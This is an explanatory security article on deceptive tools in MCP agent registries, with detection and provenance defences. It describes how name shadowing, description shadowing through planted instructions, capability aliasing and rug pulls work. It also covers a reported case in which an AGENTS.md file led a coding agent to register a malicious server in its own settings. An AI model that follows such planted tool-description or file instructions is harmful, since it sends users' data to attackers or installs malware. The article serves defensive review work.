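# Disguised and redefined tools in AI agent registries: how name shadowing and capability aliasing work, and how to find them

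## How an agent finds a tool, and the four ways a tool can deceive

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call to do things like send an email or read a file. The model receives only each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema (the machine-readable list of arguments the function accepts). The common standard for supplying tools is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Anyone can write an MCP server, a program that offers tools, and connect an agent to it. In its announcement of the July 2026 version of the standard, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

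A tool's supplier writes its name and description, and the model relies on both when deciding which tool to call. A dishonest supplier can therefore steer an agent without breaking into any system. Security researchers have given these attacks a confusing number of names, but the ones that depend on what a tool appears to be fall into four types. They are easiest to understand after seeing how an honest tool call works.

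### One honest tool call

Suppose a company gives its staff an office assistant. In MCP, the assistant application is called the host. It runs the agent and manages the connections to servers, of which there are three in this example. The company's own mail server offers `send_email`, its file server offers `read_file` and `delete_file`, and a calculator server from an outside provider offers `add`. A provider is the person or organisation that runs a server and is responsible for its tools. The host starts one client for each server, and that client holds the connection. An employee asks the assistant to add up the March invoices and mail the total to Dana.

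The host first needs to know what tools exist. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. The entry for the mail tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "title": "Send email",
  "description": "Send a message from the user's company account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":   { "type": "string", "description": "Recipient's address" },
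      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "openWorldHint": true }
}
```

The `title` is a display name for people. The `annotations` are the provider's own hints about how the tool behaves, in this case that it changes something and reaches outside parties. The Model Context Protocol's tool specification requires clients to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a server the client trusts.

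Next the host puts the definitions in front of the model. In the words of the Model Context Protocol project's architecture overview (2026), the application "combines them into a unified tool registry", and the project's sample code does this in the plainest way possible, by appending each server's tools to a single list. The model's context now holds four definitions from three servers, two of them run by the company and one by the outside provider. The model can tell which provider stands behind which tool only if the host has added that information itself. (People also use "tool registry" for the public catalogues in which they look for servers. The word covers both.)

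For this request the model needs `read_file`, then `add`, then `send_email`. It cannot run any of them. It writes out a name and a set of arguments, the host intercepts that output and works out which server should get it, and the client sends a `tools/call` request. Without its bookkeeping fields, the last of the three requests is short:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
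    "arguments": { "to": "dana@example.com", "body": "March total: 4,310" }
  }
}
```

The server runs its code and returns a result, which the host adds to the model's context.

The message has no field for the intended provider. The tool name in it must exactly match a name on the receiving server's list, but which server receives the message depends on how the host looked up the name. The July 2026 version of the protocol makes the name even more important by putting it in a header, `Mcp-Name`, on HTTP requests. A gateway (a checkpoint on the company's network) can then route and authorise calls without opening the message body. This is convenient for operators, but it also encourages security rules based only on tool names.

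By this point, the model has received the full tool definitions, including the description of each argument. The employee has seen only what the host's designers chose to display, which may be a short name and a button marked "allow". There may be no button at all, because the specification's statement that a person "SHOULD" be able to refuse a call is only a recommendation. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers' post on tool annotations (March 2026), no MCP client at that time showed the annotations in its approval prompts.

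Neither the model nor the employee has seen the tool's code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that the model cannot inspect an implementation while it plans, and that MCP has no built-in way to check a description against the code. A host can confirm that the arguments fit the schema, but it cannot confirm from the definition that `add` only adds.

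Mismatches between a tool's description and its code are common. Shi and colleagues built an automated checker on top of a language model, ran it over 19,200 pairs of descriptions and code from 2,214 real servers, and found 9.93% of the pairs inconsistent. The largest problem was functional misrepresentation, in particular descriptions that promise features the code lacks. Stale documentation can also produce a mismatch without an attacker, so this figure is not a rate of malice. Because roughly one tool in ten doesn't match its own description, a mismatch alone does little to help someone deciding which tools to admit identify a dishonest provider.

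### Four deceptions

Suppose now that the calculator provider turns dishonest, or that somebody takes over its server.

The simplest method is *name shadowing*. The calculator server adds a second tool to its list, named `send_email`. MCP allows this because names need to be unique only within one server. The specification mentions the innocent case of two servers that each offer a tool named `search`. An accidental match like this is a name collision, while name shadowing is a collision that someone has arranged to draw calls away from the trusted tool. The copied name can also be approximate, such as `send_mail` or `send-email`. If the employee's message to Dana then goes to the calculator company, the result is misbinding, meaning that one provider's tool has carried out a request meant for another's. How easily this happens depends partly on the client's rules for duplicate names, which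 vary between clients.

An attacker needs little access to shadow a tool's name. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, assume an attacker who runs another server that the same client can see, but has no control over the host, the client, the model, the legitimate server or the network. Name shadowing misleads the model first. It can also mislead the employee, who sees a familiar name in the approval prompt, and the auditor, if the log records `send_email` without recording which server received the call. Automated scanners also have difficulty with it. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains in its list of techniques that a colliding name requires no instruction text, so a filter that looks for suspicious keywords has nothing to inspect.

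*Description shadowing* changes a tool's description but not its name. The attacker rewrites the description of `add` so that, besides a line about addition, it contains directions for using `send_email`. All the definitions sit in one context, so the model may follow those directions the next time it sends mail. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this on a working coding agent in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The attacker needs to control only one description in the session, and the agent never has to call `add`. Only the model reads the planted text. The employee sees the genuine mail tool, and the log shows the genuine provider. The attack alters the call's arguments, so a reviewer who does not read them will miss it.

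*Capability aliasing* means offering a capability under a second name, so that rules and logs tied to the first name miss it. Suppose the company requires a person's approval for every call to `delete_file`. The calculator server now offers `tidy_workspace`, and the code behind it deletes files. The approval rule never fires, and a search of the logs for `delete_file` misses the deletions. Aliasing is harder for the attacker than either form of shadowing, because the attacker must control the code as well as the text, and the code must be able to reach the files. The last condition can be easy to meet. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that MCP servers often run with the privileges of the user who hosts them, so a calculator on the employee's own machine may well have access to the employee's documents.

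Aliasing mainly misleads the auditor and whoever wrote the rule. It need not mislead the model. If `tidy_workspace` is accurately described as removing old files, the model picks it with correct information, and the rule still has no effect. In the dishonest variant, the description is false too, so the model and the employee are also misled. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up tool that is described as searching local files by name but whose code deletes the file. Annotations don't help against a provider willing to do that. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that a server can claim to be read-only "and delete your files anyway".

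A provider can create an alias by accident. For example, a `write_file` tool that can overwrite a document with an empty one has much of the power of `delete_file`.

The remaining deception is *change after approval*, which the security literature usually calls a rug pull. The calculator server passes review with one harmless tool. Weeks later, the provider adds a `send_email` tool, rewrites the description of `add`, or changes the code without changing any definitions. The attacker must control the server when the change is made, but need not have controlled it at the start. Shen and colleagues outline two scenarios, one in which an intruder takes over a maintainer's account six months after the review, and another in which someone buys the server's web domain when its registration lapses. The model works from whatever list it currently receives, so the people misled are the user who approved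 the server and the auditor whose report describes an earlier version.

An MCP server may change its tool list at any time, and a host can subscribe to notices of changes. According to the architecture overview, when a notice arrives, the application immediately refreshes its registry and updates the tools available to the model. This sequence has no approval step, and the protocol does not require one. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment* lists the lack of a requirement to ask for consent again as the weakness that a rug pull exploits. If only the tool's code has changed, the client has no new definition to compare with the old one.

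Harmless updates can look exactly the same from outside. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest*, describes a small database server he had just released. One of its three tools, `execute_sql`, runs database queries and is "read-only for the moment". If he later allows it to write, its name and arguments can stay the same, and anyone who approved it to read data will have a tool that can change data.

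Attackers can combine these methods, for example by submitting a clean server, waiting for approval, and then using a copied name or a planted description. Invariant Labs observed that description shadowing through a rug pull could hijack an agent without the malicious server ever appearing in the log the user sees.

### Two meanings of "tool shadowing"

Published work has used "tool shadowing" for two of these attacks almost since the phrase appeared. In April 2025, Invariant Labs used it for a description that alters how the agent treats another server's tool. That same month, a passage on Willison's weblog described "Cross-Server Tool Shadowing", in which a malicious server can "override or intercept calls" to a trusted one. That wording fits a copied name at least as well as a planted description.

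The taxonomies that followed tend to emphasize names. Shen and colleagues compiled MCP-38, a list of 38 threats to MCP, by going through the protocol and asking what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust in each part. They compared the candidates with existing security frameworks, dropped any for which they found no documented attack, and sorted the rest into five groups by the kind of countermeasure each needs. A laboratory demonstration was enough to keep a threat on the list, so an entry is evidence that an attack works, but not of how often it happens.

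Entry MCP-13, "Tool Shadowing / Name Spoofing", covers tools whose names or descriptions win the model's choice away from legitimate ones. The next entry, MCP-14, "Cross-Server Tool Shadowing", has two incompatible definitions. The summary table has a malicious server overriding another's tools through a name conflict. The full entry describes instructions that stay in the model's context and change how it uses other servers' tools, which is Invariant Labs' meaning. MCP-16 is the rug pull. Capability aliasing has no entry of its own. (MCP-18, "Shadow MCP Servers", is a different matter again: servers that someone runs inside an organisation without authorisation.)

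*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by the part of the system that should stop each one. It defines "Tool Shadowing" as a tool or server whose name and description closely mimic those of a trusted one, and it makes registries and the supply chain responsible for preventing it. It classifies the planted description separately, as a "Cross-Origin Violation", and assigns its prevention to the server that runs the tools. That assignment is debatable, because the server in the office example belongs to the attacker. But the paper is right to separate the two attacks, because neither checking for duplicate names nor removing instructions from descriptions would stop both. A scanner advertised as detecting "tool shadowing" may look for either attack, so a buyer has to ask which.

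From here on, *name shadowing* means deliberately giving a tool a look-alike name, and *description shadowing* means writing a tool description that changes how the model uses another tool. The phrase "tool shadowing" appears only where a source uses it.

### The older problem in package registries

Most of these deceptions have precedents in the public package catalogues, such as the Python Package Index, from which programmers install much of their code. In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a malicious package under a misspelling of a popular package's name, so that someone who mistypes the name installs it. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a public package with the same name as one in a company's private catalogue, and an installer that checks both catalogues may fetch the wrong one. Rug pulls have a precedent in packages on the Python index that, as Invariant Labs points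 out, became harmful some time after their first upload.

Anbiaee and colleagues consider this confusion of names the closest conventional analogue to misbinding. They write that experience with package systems showed that a familiar name is not enough and that each item must be tied to an authenticated publisher, for example through signatures or transparency logs. MCP does not require an equivalent for tools.

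Unlike a package installer, an agent relies on a language model to resolve the ambiguity. An installer follows a fixed rule, such as matching the exact name and then taking the highest version number. Even if the rule is bad, an engineer can read it, predict its results and fix it. When the office assistant has two plausible mail tools, the model compares their names, descriptions and schemas with the employee's request, but nobody can look up the rule it uses to choose. An attacker can also try to influence that choice through persuasive wording. Anbiaee and colleagues found that descriptions written to sound authoritative could send a request to the wrong provider, or make it unclear which provider to use, even when the names did not match.

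The outcome can vary between models and between runs of the same model. In those tests, GPT-5.4 often picked the attacker's tool outright when the resemblance was strong, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often stopped to ask. The researchers also had to define a separate measure of whether a repeated request reaches the same provider each time.

Shen and colleagues call look-alike tools the "typosquatting of the agentic era". The comparison fits names, although a typosquatter relies on human error and a well-written tool description does not. It does not fit description shadowing, because the description of `add` can change what the office assistant does with `send_email`, whereas a calculator package's documentation has no effect on how an installer treats a mail package.

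## Listing every tool and resolving duplicate names

A reviewer who has to judge an agent's tools first needs a complete list of them. The configuration files on disk are a better starting point than the agent or the host's settings screen, because the host uses them to determine what to launch. The agent can report only the definitions in its context, so it would miss a server that starts on the employee's machine but offers no tools. The settings screen can also omit the tools. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, compared four popular hosts and found two styles of display, one of which shows only a server's name, its connection status and an on/off switch.

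### A server that nobody chose

A case from October 2026 shows how a server can get into those files. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company's researchers found a file called `AGENTS.md` in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex look for a file with this name in the folder where they start, and treat its contents as project instructions. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes, but a section near the end contained instructions for the agent to change its own configuration. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the new entry registered a "project tools" server in Codex's machine-wide settings, with a launch command that installed a known malicious package. Codex would have loaded the entry in later sessions, whatever folder the user was working in.

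Forever Security says it stopped the agent on the customer's machine before any code ran. Its researchers then ran the attacker's file on an isolated virtual machine and report that the attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the package. These figures come from a company that sells monitoring for this kind of risk, and it could not determine how the file had reached the customer. Even so, the test shows that an agent with permission to edit its own settings can add a server that nobody chose. SecurityWeek describes another attack, SymJack, in which a disguised file link leads a coding agent to register a malicious server in the same way.

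The launch command caused the damage in the Codex case. The server did not have to offer any tools, so a list of tools could have missed it. Starting every configured server to list its tools would have run that command, so the reviewer has to read the configuration entries first.

The text of each entry matters as well as its presence. Check Point Research found that Codex could load servers from a settings file inside a project folder, and that it trusted any entry in that file regardless of its contents. Someone could therefore get a harmless entry accepted and later swap in a different command. Techzine reported that OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.23.0, but the case is a good reason to search project folders and copy entries in full.

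### The inventory procedure

For the office assistant, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Find every configuration file that can add a server. This includes the host's machine-wide settings, settings inside project folders, and the settings of any gateway that combines servers.
2. Copy each server entry before starting anything. For a local server, the entry holds a launch command and its arguments, and for a remote server it holds a web address. Record the names of any passwords or access tokens, but not their values.
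3. Find the person who added each entry and the reason. Leave an entry switched off if nobody can explain it.
4. Start the remaining servers in an isolated environment and send each one a `tools/list` request, using the same credentials as the agent. Save the complete definitions.
5. Add the host's built-in tools.
6. Compare the result with the list that the host actually sends to the model, and explain every difference.

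In the fourth step, a server can return its tool list in pages, so the reviewer has to keep requesting pages until none are left. The protocol also lets the list depend on the caller's authorisation, so a reviewer with an administrator's account may see different tools from the ones the agent gets.

Some servers will not respond. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers from the official catalogue; 37.5% failed to start properly and another 13.3% needed credentials. A company's installed servers should start more reliably than a random sample, but a server that fails today still belongs in the inventory because it may work after the next update.

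The list should include built-in tools because a server can copy their names too. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* warns that a malicious server could register the same name as a host's built-in tool, such as `read_file`, and receive calls meant for the host's version. The paper proposes identifying each tool by its origin as well as its name.

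Differences found in the last step often come from bugs rather than attacks. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) sorted 407 bug reports from MCP server projects and attributed 19 of the faults to tool registration or discovery. Such faults can leave a tool duplicated, missing or invisible to clients. Li and Gao found that hosts would still invoke a removed tool if the model picked it from the conversation history, so it is safer to start a new session after removing one.

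Each tool then gets its own record. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, recommends keeping the server, the package version, a digest of the content and the tool's place in the original list. A digest, or hash, is a short fingerprint computed from the text, which changes if the text changes. For the office assistant's mail tool, the record might be:

```json
{
  "tool": "send_email",
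  "server_label": "company-mail",
  "claimed_provider": "Company IT department",
  "configured_in": "/etc/assistant/mcp.json",
  "address": "https://mail.example.com/mcp",
  "package_version": "3.2.0",
  "definition_hash": "sha256:...",
  "listed_on": "2026-12-01"
}
```

The provider is only "claimed" at this stage, because showing who runs the server requires other evidence, such as a signature or a verified namespace.

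### The protocol's naming rules

Once the inventory is complete, the reviewer can look for duplicate names. The Model Context Protocol does little to prevent them. The relevant rules, on the *Tools* page of its 28 July 2026 specification, are all recommendations ("should"), not requirements ("must").

| Subject | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 to 128 characters | should |
| Upper and lower case | Treat as different | should |
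| Characters | Only ASCII letters, digits, underscore, hyphen and dot | should |
| Spaces, commas and other special characters | Avoid | should not |
| Uniqueness | Within one server | should |
| Same name on several servers | The client tells them apart, for example with a prefix | should |
| Server's self-declared name | Do not rely on it to tell tools apart | should not |

ASCII is the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation. A server that puts a Cyrillic letter in a tool name goes against a recommendation but doesn't violate a requirement, and a client that accepts the name doesn't violate one either. The same page has a stricter rule for the settings that copy a tool's arguments into HTTP headers. If one of those settings is invalid, a client using HTTP must exclude the tool from its list.

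An earlier Model Context Protocol proposal, accepted before the current text, limited tool names to 64 characters and allowed forward slashes. Its security section read, "None. Standardizing tool name format does not introduce new security risks." That is fair, but it leaves out a benefit. An operator can choose to enforce the recommended character set by refusing any tool whose name falls outside it.

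Tools from honest providers regularly share names. Microsoft's 2025 survey, *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, examined 1,470 servers from two catalogues and found 775 tools with name collisions. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers, `execute_query` on 11 and `send_message` on nine. The survey called for formal namespaces in the protocol, but the protocol's July 2026 text still leaves the problem to clients. *MCP tool collision logs* (KyMidd, 2025) shows a collision between well-known products, with Atlassian's and Azure's servers both offering `search`.

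In the bug report *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes connecting one server for GitHub, which stores code, and another for the note-taking program Obsidian. Both servers offered a tool named `get_file_contents`. When the user wanted a note from Obsidian, Cursor 0.48.2 called GitHub's tool, which failed because the request lacked an `owner` argument.

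The user noticed only because the two tools took different arguments. An attacker who copies `send_email` can also copy its input schema, and then the misdirected call raises no error.

### What clients do with a duplicate

Clients follow several policies, and the differences are easiest to see with the company's `send_email` and the calculator server's copy.

| Policy | Result for the office assistant | Main cost |
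|---|---|---|
| Reject | The host reports an error | The agent may stop working until someone steps in |
| Prefix | The model sees `mail__send_email` and `calc__send_email` | Names grow longer, and rules have to use the new names |
| Keep both, with a number | The model sees `send_email` and `alt_1_send_email` | Neither name identifies its provider |
| Let one win | The model sees a single `send_email` | Calls may go to the wrong provider with no warning |

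The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, raises an error on a duplicate tool name, according to Microsoft's survey. The agent framework Pydantic AI also rejects duplicates. Rejection works well while a reviewer is deciding whether to admit a server, because the reviewer can resolve the conflict. It works less well in a running service, where a hostile server could cause an outage by adding a name that is already in use.

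Most of the major coding agents use prefixes. Microsoft's survey lists Claude Code among them, and *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026) reports that Cursor puts `mcp_` and the server's name before each tool's name and that Codex has adopted namespacing. The formats differ, and *MCP Tool Naming* gives the example of a tool that appears as `AEM/getNodeContent` in VS Code and Copilot CLI but as `mcp__plugin_dx-aem_AEM__getNodeContent` in Claude Code. These clients ignore names they don't recognise in an agent's tool list, so an operator who copies a list from one client to another can lose entries without warning.

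A prefix can also fail to separate two tools if the separator is an underscore. Suppose the server `mail` has a tool called `archive_send`, and the server `mail_archive` has a tool called `send`. In Cursor's format, both become `mcp_mail_archive_send`. A slash avoids this as long as the client rejects slashes in server and tool names. For logs and rules, storing the server and tool in separate fields is safer still.

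A prefix also doesn't guarantee that the call reaches the right server. Li and Gao found that Cursor, despite its prefixes, ran whichever of two same-named tools came first in its list. The person approving a call may not see the prefix, either. In May 2025, Fenner's *agent: Namespace MCP server tools* fixed a bug in the code editor Zed that made requests fail when two servers used the same tool name. Zed now adds the server's name to the tool name it gives the model, but its interface still shows the tool name as the server supplied it. An employee could see just `send_email` for either tool.

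A prefix is unreliable if it comes from the name an MCP server declares for itself. The calculator server can declare `company-mail`, and that prefix would make the attacker's tool look more trustworthy than it did without one. This is a practical reason for the specification's advice against relying on self-declared names.

A label chosen by the operator is better. ToolHive, a gateway from Stacklok, by default uses the name that the operator gave the server when deploying it. In Agno's *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025), the developer sets the prefix, but it is optional and so can be forgotten. Even a label in the operator's own settings should be checked, because someone else may have chosen it. In the Codex attack, the planted file supplied the innocent-sounding label "project tools". Catalogues such as mcp.so display example configurations for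 people to copy, and the provider may have chosen the names in them. Li and Gao also warn of servers with misleading names such as `github-mcp`. The reviewer should therefore assign the labels when admitting the servers.

The Java framework Spring AI keeps both tools and numbers the later one. Spring's *Class DefaultMcpToolNamePrefixGenerator* adds a prefix such as `alt_1_` only if a name is already in use, so the first tool to register keeps the plain name. If the calculator server connects first, its copy keeps the name `send_email` and the company's genuine tool becomes `alt_1_send_email`.

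The most dangerous policy is to let one tool silently replace the other. This can happen by accident if a developer stores tools in a table keyed by name, because each new entry overwrites any earlier one with the same name. In *I Wired 8 MCP Servers Into One Claude Agent*, Imoto says this sent issues meant for GitHub to Linear, a different project tracker. The anecdote is weak evidence about any particular client, because it conflicts with Microsoft's account of Claude Code and cites a version of the specification that does not seem to exist. Even so, it is sensible to check for duplicates at start-up and refuse to run if there are any, as Imoto recommends.

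Many of these accounts date from 2025 or early 2026, and an update can change a client's behaviour. An operator can test the current version with two harmless servers that offer the same tool name but return different words. Calling the tool shows which server answers, and repeating the test with the servers in the opposite order shows whether order matters. The approval prompt and the log show whether a person could have told the two tools apart.

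### Names that are almost the same

These policies apply only to exact duplicates. If the calculator server calls its tool `send_emai1`, with the digit one in place of the last letter, a client that rejects duplicates won't treat it as a duplicate of `send_email`. The reviewer needs a separate check for similar names.

Suppose the company has also added a help-desk server with a tool called `create_support_ticket`. The table compares possible new names with the trusted ones. "Edits" is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other.

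| New name | Trusted name | Edits | Simplest check that finds it |
|---|---|---:|---|
| `send_email` | `send_email` | 0 | Exact match |
| `Send-Email` | `send_email` | 3 | Exact match, ignoring case and separators |
| `send_emai1` | `send_email` | 1 | Edit distance |
| `send_email` with a Cyrillic "a" | `send_email` | 1 | Permitted characters |
| `email_send` | `send_email` | 10 | Same words in any order |
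| `generate_support_incident` | `create_support_ticket` | 9 | Similarity of meaning |

Exact matching should come first, and it finds more duplicates if the checking program converts names to lower case and removes underscores, hyphens and dots. `Send-Email`, `sendEmail` and `send_email` then all become `sendemail`. The inventory keeps the original spelling because the client may treat these as different tools.

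*Edit distance* catches small spelling changes, but the threshold has to be low. `send_emai1` and `send_mail` are each one edit from `send_email`. A threshold of two also flags `read_email`, a reasonable name for a different tool. Catching the support example would require a threshold of nine, which would also flag `send_email` and `read_file`, since they are only six edits apart. No single threshold catches both `send_emai1` and `generate_support_incident` without many false alarms.

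Shen and colleagues give look-alike letters as one example of name spoofing. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" on screen, but a computer treats it as a different character. Edit distance would count the swap as one change, but a reviewer would see two identical names in the flagged pair and might dismiss the alert as an error. Refusing every character outside the protocol's recommended set is simpler. That still leaves confusable ASCII characters, such as the letter "l" and the digit "1", which the program can replace with a common symbol before comparing names.

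Edit distance misses *reordered words*. `email_send` is ten edits from `send_email`, the maximum for two ten-character names. Splitting each name into words, sorting them alphabetically and comparing the results catches these pairs. Honest providers produce them too. Microsoft's list of similar names includes `web_search` and `search_web`, and `google_search` and `search_google`.

*Similarity of meaning* is the only check in the table that finds the support example from Shen and colleagues. The names `create_support_ticket` and `generate_support_incident` share only the word "support", yet an employee could use either tool to report a broken printer. A program can compare the names with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The comparison should also cover the tools' descriptions, since a short name may carry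 too little meaning.

This check produces the most false alarms. Microsoft's survey lists 23 similar names for web-search tools alone, and a company may have good reasons to use more than one. The check also misses capability aliases such as `tidy_workspace`, because a provider who wants to hide a deletion tool will avoid describing it like `delete_file`. Name shadowing is easier to find this way, because the copy has to resemble the original closely enough for agents to call it instead.

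Afsar's results suggest that a close match in both name and description is rare among honest providers. Afsar compared 2,756 distinct tools by the words they shared, giving rarer words more weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, 2.8% of tools scored at least 0.70 against another tool, and every such match was between tools on the same server. This is compatible with the many name collisions Microsoft found, because two honest providers can both call a tool `search` and describe it in different words. A new tool that closely matches another provider's name and description therefore deserves prompt attention. However, the sample covered only 195 servers that run locally, and the method misses tools that do the same thing but are described in different words.

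### How many comparisons

Checking n tools against each other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The office assistant's original four tools give six pairs, which a person can check by eye. Forty tools give 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, and the largest server in Afsar's sample, with 300 tools, would alone give 44,850. A computer can score that many pairs quickly, but a person has time to read only the ones it flags.

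Reviewers can reduce the work by comparing only tools from different servers. If the 40 tools come from five servers with eight tools each (eight was the median in Afsar's sample), 140 of the 780 pairs are within a single server and 640 are between servers. The pairs within a server are mostly related tools such as `list_tasks` and `update_task`, and mixing them up does not send a request to the wrong provider. Adding a sixth server with eight tools requires only 8 × 40 = 320 new comparisons between servers.

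The reviewer then decides what to do with each flagged pair. Two legitimate search tools can both stay if employees need them, under labels the operator has chosen. If the agent needs only one, the reviewer should switch the other off, which removes it from the model's list so that the model can't call it by mistake. The reviewer records the decision and the reason in the inventory so that the next reviewer doesn't have to repeat the investigation. If two tools appear to be the company's `send_email`, comparing their text cannot show which is genuine, so the reviewer has to trace each one to whoever runs its server.

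## Proving who supplies a tool

A provider can give a tool any name, so a name is weak evidence of where the tool comes from, even when no other tool shares it. Suppose the company's mail server goes offline and its tools drop out of the office assistant's list. The calculator server's `send_email` is now the only tool with that name, so a check for duplicates won't flag it.

The provider also writes the rest of the definition, so it has the same weakness. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes an attacker who copies a document scanner's name, description and schema, and lists the real company as the provider.

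Proof of origin has to rest on something the real provider controls and an impostor does not, such as an internet domain, an account on a service like GitHub, or a private cryptographic key. The reviewer also has to know which domain, account or key belongs to the real provider, because an attacker can easily prove control of their own domain.

### Verified names in the official registry

In September 2025, the Model Context Protocol project (2025) opened an official public registry, a central list that other catalogues can copy from. The registry stores each server's description and location, while the code stays on package services such as npm. It held just over 23,700 servers on 20 August 2026, according to StackOne's *The MCP Registry*, although the project still describes it as a preview.

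Each server has a two-part name, such as `io.github.alice/weather-server`. The part before the slash is the namespace, and a publisher must prove control of it before publishing. The Model Context Protocol's authentication guide describes three ways to do this.

| Method | What the publisher does | Resulting namespace |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub login | Logs in to a GitHub account | `io.github.` and the account name |
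| DNS record | Adds a public key to the domain's DNS settings | The domain in reverse, such as `com.example` |
| Web file | Puts a public key in a file at a fixed address on the domain | The domain in reverse |

In both domain methods, the publisher signs a timestamp with a private key at login. The registry then fetches the matching public key from the domain and checks the signature. Only someone who controls the domain's settings or website should be able to put the public key there.

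With the GitHub method, a publisher must now be an Owner of an organisation to use its namespace. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could publish or overwrite a server under the organisation's name.

A publisher with a genuine namespace could still point a registry entry at someone else's package, so the registry runs a second check. According to Model Context Protocol's package documentation, an npm package's own settings file must include an `mcpName` field that matches the server's name in the registry. Container images carry an equivalent label.

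These checks have had bugs. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) describes a case in which the registry skipped the label check and accepted the listing because the service hosting the container image was refusing further requests. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) explains that, before version 1.7.6, the registry did not tie login tokens to a particular registry, so a token obtained through one could work at another. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rated this flaw low severity.

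Even when the checks work, a verified name shows little more than that the publisher controlled an account or domain when publishing. Model Context Protocol's registry overview leaves security scanning to the package services and to the marketplaces that copy the registry's data. Under *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. If a company owns `example.com`, somebody who buys `examp1e.com`, with the digit one in place of the "l", can pass every check and publish as `com.examp1e/mail`. Reviewers should compare namespaces for look-alikes, just as they compare tool names.

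The tool call also doesn't include the verified name; it identifies the tool only as `send_email`. To connect the tool to the verified name, the reviewer has to compare the package or web address in the host's configuration with the one in the registry entry. If the office assistant launches a calculator package that the provider's verified entry doesn't mention, the provider's verification doesn't cover that package.

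### Listings that outlive their owners

Many people find servers through catalogues other than the official registry, and Li and Gao measured how well six of these tracked ownership. They collected 67,057 servers in June and July 2025, shortly before the official registry opened. Smithery and npm host server files themselves. The other four, mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP, are mainly indexes that link to code elsewhere, and 99.16% of their listings pointed to GitHub.

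The four indexes did not keep checking who owned those links. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links, and for 212 of them the GitHub account no longer existed. GitHub lets anyone register a deleted account's name after 90 days, so a stranger could take the name and recreate the missing server. The index would still show the same entry, apparently from the same developer.

Another 304 links worked only because GitHub was redirecting visitors from a developer's old account name to a new one. If someone else registers the old name and creates a project with the same title, the redirect stops and users who follow the old link get that person's code.

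Li and Gao also searched 5,659 configuration examples on mcp.so and found nine GitHub access tokens that server owners had pasted in by mistake, five of which still worked. An attacker with a working token could have altered the owner's genuine server, and the altered server would still have passed a check of who owned the account. When they repeated the search after reporting the problem, they found only one token, which had expired.

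One study identified 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in an addition such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. Different developers maintained the packages in 80.6% of the groups. Much of this may be innocent, since anyone can write an unofficial MCP server for a popular product, but users can't identify the official package by its name.

All these figures count opportunities for an attack. Li and Gao did not attempt any hijacks or estimate how often others have.

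The official registry's checks would close only some of these gaps. They stop a stranger from publishing under an account that someone else currently holds. But the namespace contains the account's name, so a person who re-registers a deleted account's name could presumably pass the same login check, as could the buyer of a lapsed domain. The new owner would not have the old owner's private key, so if the provider had signed the tools, a client that has stored the original public key could detect the change.

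### Signing the definition: ETDI

Bhatt and colleagues propose a way to prove who supplies a tool with the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to MCP that aims to stop rug pulls and the impersonation of trusted tools. They call impersonation "tool poisoning", a phrase that Li and Gao use for harmful instructions in a tool's description.

The provider first creates a pair of keys and makes the public one available to clients. It could come with the host application, from a trusted list of keys, or through a certificate system like the one that websites use. The provider then signs the whole tool definition, including its name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. A signed definition for the office assistant's mail tool might look like this:

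```json
{
  "definition": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "provider": "example.com",
    "version": "3.2.0",
    "description": "Send a message from the user's company account.",
    "inputSchema": { "...": "..." },
    "outputSchema": { "...": "..." },
    "permissions": ["mail.send"]
  },
  "signature": "..."
}
```

Changing any character in the definition makes the signature invalid. The client checks the signature with the named provider's public key before showing the tool to the employee or the model. It then looks up what the employee approved earlier.

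| What the client finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Missing or invalid signature | Hides the tool, shows a warning or blocks it |
| Valid signature, new tool | Asks for approval |
| Same version and same content | Accepts it without asking again |
| Same version but different content | Logs possible tampering and asks again |
| Newer version | Asks for approval |
| Older version | Logs a warning and follows the operator's policy |

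After an approval, the client stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition for the next comparison.

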